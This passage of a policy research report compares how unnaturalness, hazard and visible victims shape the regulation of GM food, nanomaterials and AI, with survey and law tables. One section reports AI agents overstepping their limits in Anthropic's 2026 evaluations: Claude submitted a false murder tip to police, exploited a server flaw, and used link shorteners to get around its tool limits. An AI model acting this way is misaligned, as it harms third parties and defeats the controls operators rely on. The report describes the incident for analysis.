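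These laws are the best evidence against both explanations. Nobody had died in the kind of disaster they describe, and the New York legislature cited only "concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks. By the measure of Wiener and colleagues, the laws are quite precautionary. But they asked little of the industry, since the legislature noted that the main developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such disasters.

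### Federal attempts to override state law

State laws provide most of the AI-specific regulation in the United States, and the federal government has tried to limit them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also called for a federal law to override state ones, with an exemption for child-safety laws. Chatbot laws that protect minors would therefore probably survive, but the exemption would not cover state laws on frontier AI models.

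A draft House bill of June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). This could move the most capable models from 2 to 3 or 4. So the strictest federal proposal concerns models with no visible victims. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November 2026 midterm elections, though she thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.

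### Infrastructure, finance and business

The AI Act treats AI used in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity as high-risk if its failure could endanger people. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the rules for some uses, including critical infrastructure, now start in December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, they start in August 2028.

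The 2026 amendment also stopped counting AI that only improves efficiency, automation or convenience as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. Both changes ease the requirements for ordinary business uses, which few people in the survey of 100 uses found unnatural.

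Older laws already cover some automation. Since 2018, EU financial law has required firms that trade by algorithm to notify regulators and be able to cancel all their orders at once. In California, a company needs a state permit to run cars with no human on board. Few participants in the survey of 100 uses called such cars unnatural, but nearly all called them risky. Strict law on driverless cars follows perceived risk and the long tradition of licensing drivers and vehicles.

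Newer rules on business uses are mostly about deception. A Pennsylvania law passed in October 2026 requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated content that could mislead people about a product (Sidley's *AI Monitor*, 2026). Text-only advertisements are exempt. China has also issued rules on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf (IAPP's *China's new AI rules*). Many common office uses of AI, such as drafting documents or managing stock, have no specific rule in the EU or the United States.

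### How fast the laws came

The table shows the time from the first published draft or bill to the date the rules apply, counted in calendar months.

| Law | First draft | Applies from | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's measures on human-like AI | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | March 2026 | December 2026 | 9 |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
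| California SB 53 (most capable models) | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU high-risk rules on hiring, credit and infrastructure | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 |

Rules on intimacy and imitation came fastest, but the table exaggerates the difference in speed. The EU could add the deepfake ban to an existing list of prohibited practices, while the high-risk rules need technical standards that take years to write. California is a fairer comparison because the same legislature handled its chatbot and frontier bills in the same year. It passed the chatbot bill no faster, although only that bill had the support of grieving families.

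### Unnaturalness or visible victims

Visible victims are identifiable people whose suffering the public can see. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment in which people gave about twice as much to a charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Legislators may react the same way. Victims' families can also testify, and their lawsuits can make a company's internal documents public.

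Companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes have visible victims and also involve machines in intimate parts of life, so either explanation could account for their strict treatment. The details of the laws fit the explanation based on victims better. Survey participants found robot romance the most unnatural of the uses discussed earlier, yet SB 243 does not stop an adult from having a romance with a chatbot. It mainly addresses suicide and the protection of minors, which were also the main issues in the lawsuits. This is fairly good evidence that victims matter more than unnaturalness here, although legislators often protect children more than adults even where no child is known to have been hurt.

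Harm to people does not always lead to fast or strict law. Before 2021 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of software that scored their risk. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The European Commission proposed the AI Act three months later, but its rules on software that assesses people for benefits will not apply until December 2027.

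China is hard to explain by victims alone, because its measures on human-like AI came quickly and without lawsuits as prominent as the American ones. IAPP mentions worries about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially among minors and older people. Chinese officials may have been reacting to cases abroad, or to harm they expected. The measures apply to AI that imitates a human personality, which is the strongest sign in any of these laws that unnaturalness might matter. But a human-like manner is also how a chatbot makes people dependent on it, so the measures could equally be aimed at preventing dependence.

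Visible victims explain the content of the American chatbot and deepfake laws better than perceived unnaturalness does. Neither explains the laws on the most capable models, where legislators acted on expert warnings and in line with companies' existing practices.

### Scores

| Group | Perceived unnaturalness | Evidence of hazard | Visible victims | Regulatory stringency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
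| Imitation and intimacy | High for romance, medium for therapy | Medium for chatbots, high for sexual deepfakes | Many | 4 for sexual deepfakes in the EU and the US; for companion chatbots, 2 in the EU and in US states with laws, 3 in China |
| Decisions about people | Medium | Medium | Many, but less publicised | 2 in the EU and China, 4 for practices the EU bans; 0 to 2 in most of the US |
| Most capable models | Not measured, probably medium | Medium | None of the kind the laws describe | 2 in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027; 3 in China for public services |
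| Infrastructure, finance and business | Low | Medium for driverless cars, low for most office uses | Some in traffic, few elsewhere | 3 for driverless cars in California; 2 for algorithmic trading in the EU; 0 for most office uses |

The unnaturalness scores come from the survey of 100 uses. The survey's closest match to the most capable models was AI control of nuclear launches, which scored medium. The models' hazard score is medium for the same reason as the score for synthetic DNA orders. Chatbots' hazard score is also medium, because the deaths are well documented but the chatbots' part in them is disputed.

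## Whether unnaturalness predicts strictness across the cases

The strictest AI rules protect visible victims, and the AI uses that seem least natural did not always get strict rules. The results for the other technologies were also mixed, so the hypothesis should be tested on all the cases together.

The table lists the cases from strictest to least strict, under the rules in force in December 2026. Each row is one technology in one jurisdiction. California represents the United States where only states have the relevant AI rules. "Existing law" in the last column means the technology fell into a legal category that lawmakers had already created. "Guess" marks technologies whose unnaturalness nobody has measured.

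| Technology | Where | Unnaturalness | Hazard | Strictness | Leading rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titanium dioxide in food | EU | Low | Medium | 4 | Easy to do without |
| Sexual deepfakes | EU | Not measured | High | 4 | Visible victims |
| Sexual deepfakes | US | Not measured | High | 4 | Visible victims |
| GM food | EU | High | Low | 3 | Distrust, supermarkets, voting rules |
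| Gene-edited plants | EU | Medium | Low | 3 | Existing law |
| Synthetic organisms outdoors | EU | High | Low | 3 | Existing law |
| Synthetic organisms outdoors | US | High | Low | 3 | Existing law |
| Engineered microbes in tanks | US | Medium | Low | 3 | Existing law |
| Cultivated meat | EU | High | Low | 3 | Existing law |
| Cultivated meat | US (federal) | High | Low | 3 | Existing law |
| Long carbon nanotubes | US | Low | High | 3 | Existing law |
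| New nanomaterials in food | EU | Low | Low | 3 | Existing law |
| Titanium dioxide in food | US | Low | Medium | 3 | Existing law |
| Driverless cars | California | Low | Medium | 3 | Perceived risk |
| GM food | US | High | Low | 2 | Existing law |
| Engineered microbes in tanks | EU | Medium | Low | 2 | Existing law |
| Long carbon nanotubes | EU | Low | High | 2 | Existing law |
| Herbal supplements | EU | Low | Medium | 2 | Existing law |
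| Herbal supplements | US | Low | Medium | 2 | Industry interests |
| AI companions | EU | High | Medium | 2 | General chatbot rules |
| AI companions | California | High | Medium | 2 | Visible victims |
| AI in hiring and credit | EU | Medium | Medium | 2 | Existing law |
| Most capable AI models | EU | Medium (guess) | Medium | 2 | Expert warnings |
| Most capable AI models | California | Medium (guess) | Medium | 2 | Expert warnings |
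| New nanomaterials in food | US | Low | Low | 1 | Existing law |
| Orders of synthetic DNA | US | Low (guess) | Medium | 1 | No known attack |
| Irradiated plants | EU | Medium | Low | 0 | Long use |
| Orders of synthetic DNA | EU | Low (guess) | Medium | 0 | Existing law |
| Office uses of AI | EU | Low | Low | 0 | Low perceived risk |
| Office uses of AI | US | Low | Low | 0 | Low perceived risk |

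The table omits nanomaterials in cosmetics because their score depends on the ingredient. It also omits American rules on AI decisions about people because they vary too much by state. GM crops appear only as food.

### Comparing the rows two at a time

Because the strictness scores are only ranks, it is better to compare two rows at a time than to average them. Cultivated meat in the EU seems more unnatural than herbal supplements there and faces stricter law, so unnaturalness puts this pair in the right order. Hazard puts it in the wrong order, because there is more evidence that supplements cause harm. A pair does not count if the two rows tie on strictness or on the predictor. The measure for each predictor is:

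share in the right order = right pairs / (right pairs + wrong pairs)

A predictor that does no better than a coin toss scores about 50%. Leaving out the two deepfake rows, which have no unnaturalness score, the other 28 are distributed as follows:

| Predictor and level | Strictness 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnaturalness: high | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unnaturalness: medium | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
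| Unnaturalness: low | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hazard: high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard: medium | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazard: low | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Unnaturalness correctly predicts which of two cases is stricter in 119 pairs and gets 58 wrong, so it is right in 67% of them. Hazard is right in 78 pairs and wrong in 89, or 47%. The comparison of high and medium unnaturalness shows how the pairs are counted. Five highly unnatural cases score 3 for strictness, and each is stricter than five of the medium cases, which makes 25 right pairs. The three highly unnatural cases that score 2 are each stricter than one medium case and less strict than two, which adds 3 right pairs and 6 wrong ones.

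Unnaturalness therefore orders the cases better than hazard does, as the hypothesis predicts. But the result is weak, because randomly shuffling the 28 strictness scores would produce a figure of 67% or higher, or 33% or lower, about one time in six.

The hypothesis also fits the highly unnatural cases better than the fairly natural ones. All eight highly unnatural cases have some binding rule, and five of the six with little evidence of hazard need approval beforehand. Under the hypothesis, the nine cases that seem fairly natural but have medium or high evidence of hazard should have loose rules, but their scores run from 0 to 4, and four of them score at least 3. So people's dislike of the unnatural may help to produce rules, but seeming natural does not reliably prevent them.

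### How far one or two rows move the answer

The next table shows what happens to both percentages when a few rows change.

| Change | Unnaturalness | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 47% |
| Drop GM food in the EU | 65% | 49% |
| Replace it with GM planting in an EU country that bans it | 69% | 53% |
| Drop synthetic organisms outdoors, in both places | 62% | 52% |
| Add sexual deepfakes, with high unnaturalness | 73% | 59% |
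| Add sexual deepfakes, with low unnaturalness | 57% | 59% |

Replacing GM food in the EU, the most famous case, with the planting of GM crops there changes the results little. The strictness score rises to 4, the hazard score rises to medium because of herbicide-resistant weeds, and unnaturalness and hazard both predict strictness slightly better.

The deepfakes matter more. People might find a sexual deepfake highly unnatural, or they might think it harmful and dishonest but no more unnatural than an edited photograph. If they rate deepfakes as highly unnatural, unnaturalness remains clearly the better predictor of strictness, but if they give a low rating, hazard predicts it slightly better. One missing measurement, which affects two of the 30 rows, can therefore change which predictor does better.

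The rows for GM food, gene-edited plants and synthetic organisms outdoors are also not independent, because one legal choice, the EU's definition of a GMO, decides the scores for all three. The unnaturalness scores come mostly from American surveys, so applying them to Europe is a guess. Every score also rests on the same judgement, made when the laws were already known, which could have biased doubtful cases towards a pattern.

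These cases still show that high unnaturalness is neither necessary nor sufficient for strict law. The EU banned titanium dioxide in food although it seems no more unnatural than other colourings, and some engineered plants in the United States have faced no specific rule. The cases cannot show how often unnaturalness matters across everything governments regulate, or that it caused strict laws where the two occur together.

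### A random sample of 100 risks

Hammitt and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with the random sample described earlier. They drew it from a list that they built from nearly 12,000 mentions of risks in 252 sources. Two of the researchers scored each risk separately, then settled their differences by discussion. These are the patterns they found between 1970 and 2004:

| Pattern | Number of risks |
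| --- | --- |
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

The 33 equal cases include 12 for which the researchers found no information on either side. The shift towards Europe was small. The researchers calculated that it was equivalent to three to six of the 100 risks moving from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

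According to Wiener and colleagues, only five risks in the sample fully reversed in the way Vogel had described. For the nine food and agriculture risks in the sample, strictness did not differ significantly between Europe and the United States, so Europe's strictness towards GM food is not typical even of food.

The cross-case table shows a similar balance across 13 technologies. The EU is stricter on three (GM food, nanomaterials in food and titanium dioxide), the United States is stricter on three (nanotubes, engineered microbes and DNA orders), and they tie on seven. Each technology has the same unnaturalness and hazard scores in both places, so neither predictor can explain the six differences.

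The researchers compared laws as written, not as officials enforced them, and recorded which side was stricter but not how strict either was. They also did not rate how unnatural or hazardous each risk was, so their data cannot test the hypothesis directly. A direct test would require scoring the strictness of all 100 laws, rating the hazard of each risk and asking the public how unnatural each one seems. That last question might mean little for many of the risks, since 17 of the 100 were occupational and 13 concerned transport.

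### GM rules in 60 countries

Another way to isolate causes is to compare rules for one technology across many countries. Vigani and Olper (2012), in *GMO Standards, Endogenous Policy and the Market for Information*, scored GM rules in 60 countries as they stood around 2008. They gave points for approval, risk assessment, labelling, traceability, keeping GM and other crops apart, and membership of international agreements, then divided each country's total by the maximum of 20. They scored approval from 0 (no procedure) to 4 (no GM crops or food allowed).

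The EU average was 0.69. The United States scored 0.35, or 7 points out of 20, and Hong Kong scored lowest at 0.10. Austria and Italy reached 0.75, while Spain, which grows GM maize, scored 0.60. The hazard of eating a GM crop is about the same everywhere, so it cannot explain this range. Differences in how unnatural people find the crops might explain it, but the researchers did not measure them.

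Vigani and Olper tested other causes on 55 countries in the published version, *GMO standards, endogenous policy and the market for information* (2013). The structure of farming, the country's institutions and whether its mass media were mostly public or private all mattered. They theorize that private outlets attract audiences with food scares, which leads consumers to ask for stricter rules. This is a plausible way for public unease to influence law, but the study does not show what people were uneasy about. They also scored written laws, and they warn that well-documented rules, such as those of EU countries, may look stricter than they are.

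### What the EPA found in 1987

The best-known evidence that public opinion steers regulators is the EPA's *Unfinished Business*, the comparison of 31 environmental problems described earlier. Its task force ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, damage to nature and damage to human welfare, such as harm to materials. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, set these rankings beside opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The polls covered 15 problems, seven of which appear below:

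| Problem | Public rank (of 15) | Experts' ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Pesticides on food | 7 | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health |
| Genetic engineering | 12 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Global warming | 15 | High for nature and welfare, low for health |

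The EPA's priorities were closer to the public's ranking, which supports one step of the hypothesis, that public feeling influences what governments do. But it is only weak evidence that the feeling is about naturalness. People ranked chemical waste first and chemicals in consumer products eleventh, although both are artificial. Genetic engineering came twelfth, but the polls predate GM food, and few people then knew much about genetic engineering.

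Allen instead attributed the gap to people worrying more about risks that others impose on them, that come from somebody they can blame, and that bring them no obvious benefit. Waste dumps fit that description, but household products, which people choose and use, do not. The fear was not always personal, since about 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious environmental problem but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health.

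The comparison has two weaknesses. The experts judged the risks that remained under existing controls, and Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaign newsletter, pointed out the study's caveat that some risks may be low because of the agency's efforts. If so, spending money on them was not a mistake. The study also compared risk with the agency's attention and resources, not with how strict its rules were.

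Public opinion was only one reason for the mismatch, and much of its influence may have been indirect. GAO, the US government's audit office, also blamed the dozen or so separate environmental statutes, each with its own standards, which left the agency little freedom to put the largest risks first. Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation wrote in the same issue of EPA Journal that Congress shared the public's view of pollution as inherently evil, while many officials did not. An opinion written into a statute can keep directing an agency long after people stop holding it, so it is hard to treat existing law and public opinion as fully separate explanations.

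### Weighing the rival explanations together

Theories of regulation differ on when rules for a new technology appear. In public-interest theories, regulators try to maximise social welfare, which would make hazard the best predictor. In private-interest theories, firms use information and influence to shape regulation in their favour, as American supplement makers did in 1994. In the life-cycle theory, which the political scientist Marver Bernstein set out in 1955, regulation starts when people recognise a problem and organise to demand action, and ends with the industry controlling its regulator.

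Asquer and Krachkovskaya, in *Uncertainty, institutions and regulatory responses to emerging technologies*, argue that these theories neglect uncertainty. Officials cannot predict what developers will do with a new technology, what effects it will have or which rules would work, so existing rules become the default, and lawmakers adjust them step by step or eventually replace them. In their example, gene editing, the EU Court applied the old GMO law, while the American government reviewed and updated its existing framework. They acknowledge that they cannot use their model to predict when lawmakers will reform the system instead of adjusting it. The EU reformed its system for gene-edited plants in 2026.

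This account fits the cross-case table well, since existing law is the leading rival explanation in 16 of the 30 rows.

But existing law is easy to use as an explanation afterwards, because almost every technology falls under some earlier statute. It predicts little unless someone can say in advance which statute will apply. It also doesn't explain why the earlier law was strict, as in the case of synthetic biology. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that governments can control a technology most easily while it is new, when they know least about its harms. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on it. The EU's exemption for irradiated plants, which farmers already grew, fits this pattern.

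The other rival explanations mostly account for why lawmakers depart from the default. Visible victims explain the newest AI laws. Distrust and pressure from supermarkets help to explain why EU governments stopped approving GM crops even though the law allowed approvals. Evidence of hazard matters when an agency must act on it, as with the cancer label for long nanotubes. Party politics fits the bans on cultivated meat but explains European strictness in general poorly. Scholars Strategy Network attributes the transatlantic gap partly to polarisation in the United States after 1990 and to the high standard of proof there, but the random sample showed only a small gap.

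### Three roles for unnaturalness

Unnaturalness can affect the law in three ways. It can be a direct cause, if lawmakers or their voters dislike artificial things and make strict laws for that reason. It can be a resource for campaigners, who use naturalness framing to win support for an aim that may have other motives. And it can be a drafting device, if lawmakers need a boundary for a law and use "what happens in nature" to draw it. The cases support these roles as follows:

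| Case | Best-supported role | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GM crops, EU | Drafting device, then campaign resource | The definition came first, and campaigners later stopped approvals |
| GM crops, US | Campaign resource, mostly outside the law | Food companies dropped GM ingredients, but approval law barely changed |
| Gene-edited and irradiated plants | Drafting device | The legal test asks whether a change could occur in nature |
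| Nanomaterials | Drafting device, in a minor way | Food and cosmetics rules cover only intentionally made materials |
| Synthetic biology | Drafting device | The EU's GMO definition already covered it |
| Cultivated meat, US states | Direct cause | Legislators banned it after federal regulators had cleared it |
| Cultivated meat, Italy | Campaign resource | The main farmers' association led the campaign |
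| Herbal supplements | Sales resource | Sellers benefit from a natural image |
| AI | None clearly | The laws mostly refer to purposes, victims or computing power |

The evidence for the drafting role is the strongest because it is in the text of the law. A reference to nature lets officials sort products before they know how dangerous each one is, and it continues to impose strict rules on later technologies that its drafters never considered. Lawmakers can also use it without disliking anything artificial. Marchant proposes a legal principle that would end the practice by forbidding discrimination against products based on how they were made. It would remove the EU's GMO definition but would not affect a ban on cultivated meat if supporters could give another reason for the ban.

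It is hard to prove that calling a technology unnatural helps a campaign, because nobody can rerun the campaign without that claim. The claim seems to work only where campaigners have powerful allies. In Europe, those allies were cautious governments and competing supermarkets. In the talks on synthetic biology under the Convention on Biological Diversity, 16 years of campaigning produced no binding rule. Supporters of a technology can use framing too, as promoters of nanotechnology did.

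The fewest cases support a direct role for perceived unnaturalness. The state bans on cultivated meat are the best example, since there was little evidence of hazard and many ranchers opposed the bans, but only Republican-voting states passed them. The rule that keeps gene-edited plants out of organic farming is a smaller example, though organic producers also had a commercial interest in it. Among the AI laws, only China's measures on human-like services come close to being an example.

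## Which AI risks are likely to get too little attention

The cases so far give modest support to the idea that unnaturalness makes laws stricter, and hardly any of that support comes from AI. Even a small bias could matter, though, if it always drew attention away from risks that feel ordinary. Suppose the attention a risk gets from the public and lawmakers is roughly:

attention = a + b × severity + c × unnaturalness + d × visible victims

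If c is above zero, two equally severe risks with equally visible victims will get different amounts of attention, and the one that seems less unnatural will get less. This leads to two predictions:

- **Too little attention** for severe risks that involve nothing bodily, intimate or human-like. Examples are racing between AI developers, the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and the handover of finance, infrastructure and routine office work to AI agents.
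- **Too much attention**, relative to severity, for intimate uses such as companion chatbots, robot carers and AI versions of dead people.

To test either prediction, we need a measure of severity that doesn't come from the public or the laws. The best one available is a survey of experts.

### What 272 experts consider most severe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts judged 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about.

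For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity:

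| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
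| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system could do through misuse, accident or its own misaligned goals, such as deceiving people or copying itself. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack.

Racing has the same average severity as dangerous capabilities but a lower chance of catastrophe. An expert who gives the five levels 5%, 10%, 35%, 30% and 20% arrives at an average of:

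0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

An expert who answers 5%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 15% also gets 3.5, but puts more weight on severe harm and less on catastrophe. The top five are so close, and their intervals overlap so much, that their order means little.

The percentages are beliefs, and there are good reasons to think they are too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and some had nominated themselves. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, although they mostly asked about events with around 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, which is a wide margin.

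"Catastrophic" also covers different outcomes. A wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, so a 21% chance of catastrophe doesn't mean a 21% chance of mass death. The number of experts behind each figure varies too. For instance, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 68 in racing and only 34 in environmental harm.

The predictions here depend more on how the risks compare than on the absolute numbers. If experts exaggerated every risk equally, the ranking would not change. But exaggeration is probably uneven, because each risk had its own group of specialists, who may worry most about the subject they chose to study.

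### What the public notices and misses

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people recognise the ways AI goes wrong. They showed 960 US participants short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Many of the 24 scenarios were modelled on real incidents, and eight experts had agreed on which kind of failure each one illustrated. In one, Waso wrongly says that no African country's name starts with K. In another, it reproduces long passages from a paywalled news article.

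Participants widely recognised failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. Although they named a wide range of possible harms, they often missed failures that came from developers' earlier choices about design, data and release.

The Delphi experts worked from a definition of racing in which competition makes developers more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems. Users tend to see the errors but not the testing that a company skipped to launch before a rival, whereas false information appears on the screen. This is fairly good evidence that racing gets less public attention than false information of the same severity, but the likely reason is that people can't see it, and how natural it seems may have nothing to do with it.

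### Checking the first prediction against the laws

The table compares risks from the expert survey, and the kinds of delegation named in the prediction, with the AI-specific laws described earlier.

| Risk | Does a bias towards the natural predict neglect? | AI-specific law in the EU and the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing between developers | Yes | None aimed at racing itself |
| Concentration of power | Yes | None; general competition law applies |
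| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Safety plans and incident reports in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Less clearly | Partly covered by the same laws |
| Agents in finance | Yes | Older EU rules on algorithmic trading; little on other uses |
| Agents in infrastructure | Yes | EU high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Agents in routine office work | Yes | None for most uses |

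Racing, concentration of power and office work fit the prediction, but dangerous capabilities do not, because lawmakers acted on them early. Infrastructure also fits poorly, at least in Europe, where lawmakers classed it as high-risk from the start. Weapons are harder to classify, because most participants in the survey of 100 AI uses found it unnatural to let AI decide on nuclear launches.

The claim that experts consider delegation a severe risk also needs some qualification, because Saeri and colleagues had no category for it. Experts rated finance, information and national security as the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, and considered finance especially exposed to fraud, security flaws and system failures. But "overreliance and unsafe use", one of the closest categories, ranked only 20th of 24 in severity. On present evidence, racing and concentration of power are therefore much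 better candidates for neglected severe risks than office agents.

### A false tip about a murder

An incident in 2026 suggests how ordinary delegation could go wrong. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it.

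Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this type of behaviour two days later, along with three others, in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier that year. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task.

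Few people in the survey of 100 uses of AI called data entry by AI unnatural, so the risks of such routine office work may get too little attention. One risk is that an AI agent persists when it should stop. If it cannot finish a task, it might try to get around a spending limit, a signature requirement or a file lock, even though these controls are meant to stop people from going ahead.

The false tip did get press attention, which seems to count against the prediction, but the case suggests that victims attract more attention than the type of failure does. Fortune's headline quoted a police statement about "real victims, grieving families". The link-shortening trick involved the same tendency to work around limits, and it would probably not have made the news by itself. This is only one case, though, and nobody was hurt.

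Anthropic found the problem and chose to publish it. It later cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That makes the problem less likely to recur in testing, but customers still use agents on the live web.

### How familiarity could lower concern

In the survey of 100 uses of AI, people with experience of a use were less likely to call it unnatural or risky. If experience causes this, concern will fall as AI agents spread, even if the agents become no safer.

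Imagine an agent that makes a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000. Someone who gives it 1,000 tasks has the following chance of never seeing one:

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If an AI agent made a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, and a million people each gave it 1,000 tasks, it would make about 100,000 serious mistakes, but about nine users in ten would have had none. Their good experience would give them reason to check its work less often, so more of the mistakes would get through. Personal experience is a poor guide to rare failures in a widely used system, whether or not the system seems natural.

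*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people overlook AI risks in ordinary settings. Yu, Carroll and Bentley surveyed 139 students, most of them graduate students in computing or data science at one private American university. Students rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also rated the risk of ten everyday applications whose descriptions named no risks, and said how willing they would be to adopt each one.

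Students' average concern was 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the applications. They rated their concern about privacy at 3.98, but their concern about a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits at 3.14. They were least concerned about an AI assistant that manages tasks and routines (2.38), although they rated the matching named risk, the psychological effects of AI, at 3.63. Among the applications, drones that respond automatically to threats concerned them most (3.45). Students were more willing to adopt the assistant that manages tasks and routines (3.83) than the drones (2.95).

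Part of the gap could come from differences between the questions. Students rated "concern" in one set and "risk" in the other, and naming a danger reminds people of it. The applications were also hypothetical, so the study provides little evidence about actual use.

Students of computing and data science were more concerned about the named risks than students of other subjects, but saw about the same risk in the applications and were more willing to adopt them. Yu and colleagues suggest that expertise makes people feel in control. People who like AI may also be more likely to study it.

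Familiarity could also raise concern. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Knowledge and use may therefore have opposite effects on concern. Most people will use office agents far more than they learn about them, so concern seems more likely to fall, but only a survey that follows the same people for several years could confirm this.

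### The opposite prediction for intimate uses

If people pay more attention to technologies that seem unnatural, intimate uses of AI should get more attention than the severity of their risks warrants. We would then expect legislators to propose more bills on these uses, pass laws on them faster, and regulate whether a machine resembles a person even where the resemblance does no harm.

American state legislators have worked more on companion chatbots than on the most capable models. But the two kinds of law are about equally strict, and the chatbot laws are mainly about minors and suicide rather than machines that resemble people.

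The expert survey contains a more direct sign of overweighting. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance, defined to include emotional dependence and treating AI as human, ranked 8th in these choices but 20th in severity. The researchers suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field more striking, or that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale left out.

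The scale probably missed some harms, because its ten kinds of harm included physical injury, financial loss, damage to rights and loss of privacy, but not loneliness, grief or mental illness. A chatbot that made a million people more isolated would have no obvious place on it. The category of overreliance also covers trusting AI in a medical emergency, so the experts who chose it were not all thinking of AI companions. The category's low severity rank is therefore weak evidence that intimate uses get too much attention.

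### Three objections

**The public does fear AI catastrophe.** *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans, representative in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential group emphasized regulation more and saw more benefits. The comparison is a little uneven, because the second group's views came from magazine interviews.

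*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also found the public more worried than the experts. Both the public and academic AI experts rated the risks above the midpoint of the scale, but the experts saw more benefits and the public's overall view was more negative. Whether the public worries less than experts depends heavily on which experts are surveyed. The experts in the 2024 survey research and build AI, whereas the Delphi experts specialise in its risks. Only 9 of the 227 Delphi participants who gave their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company.

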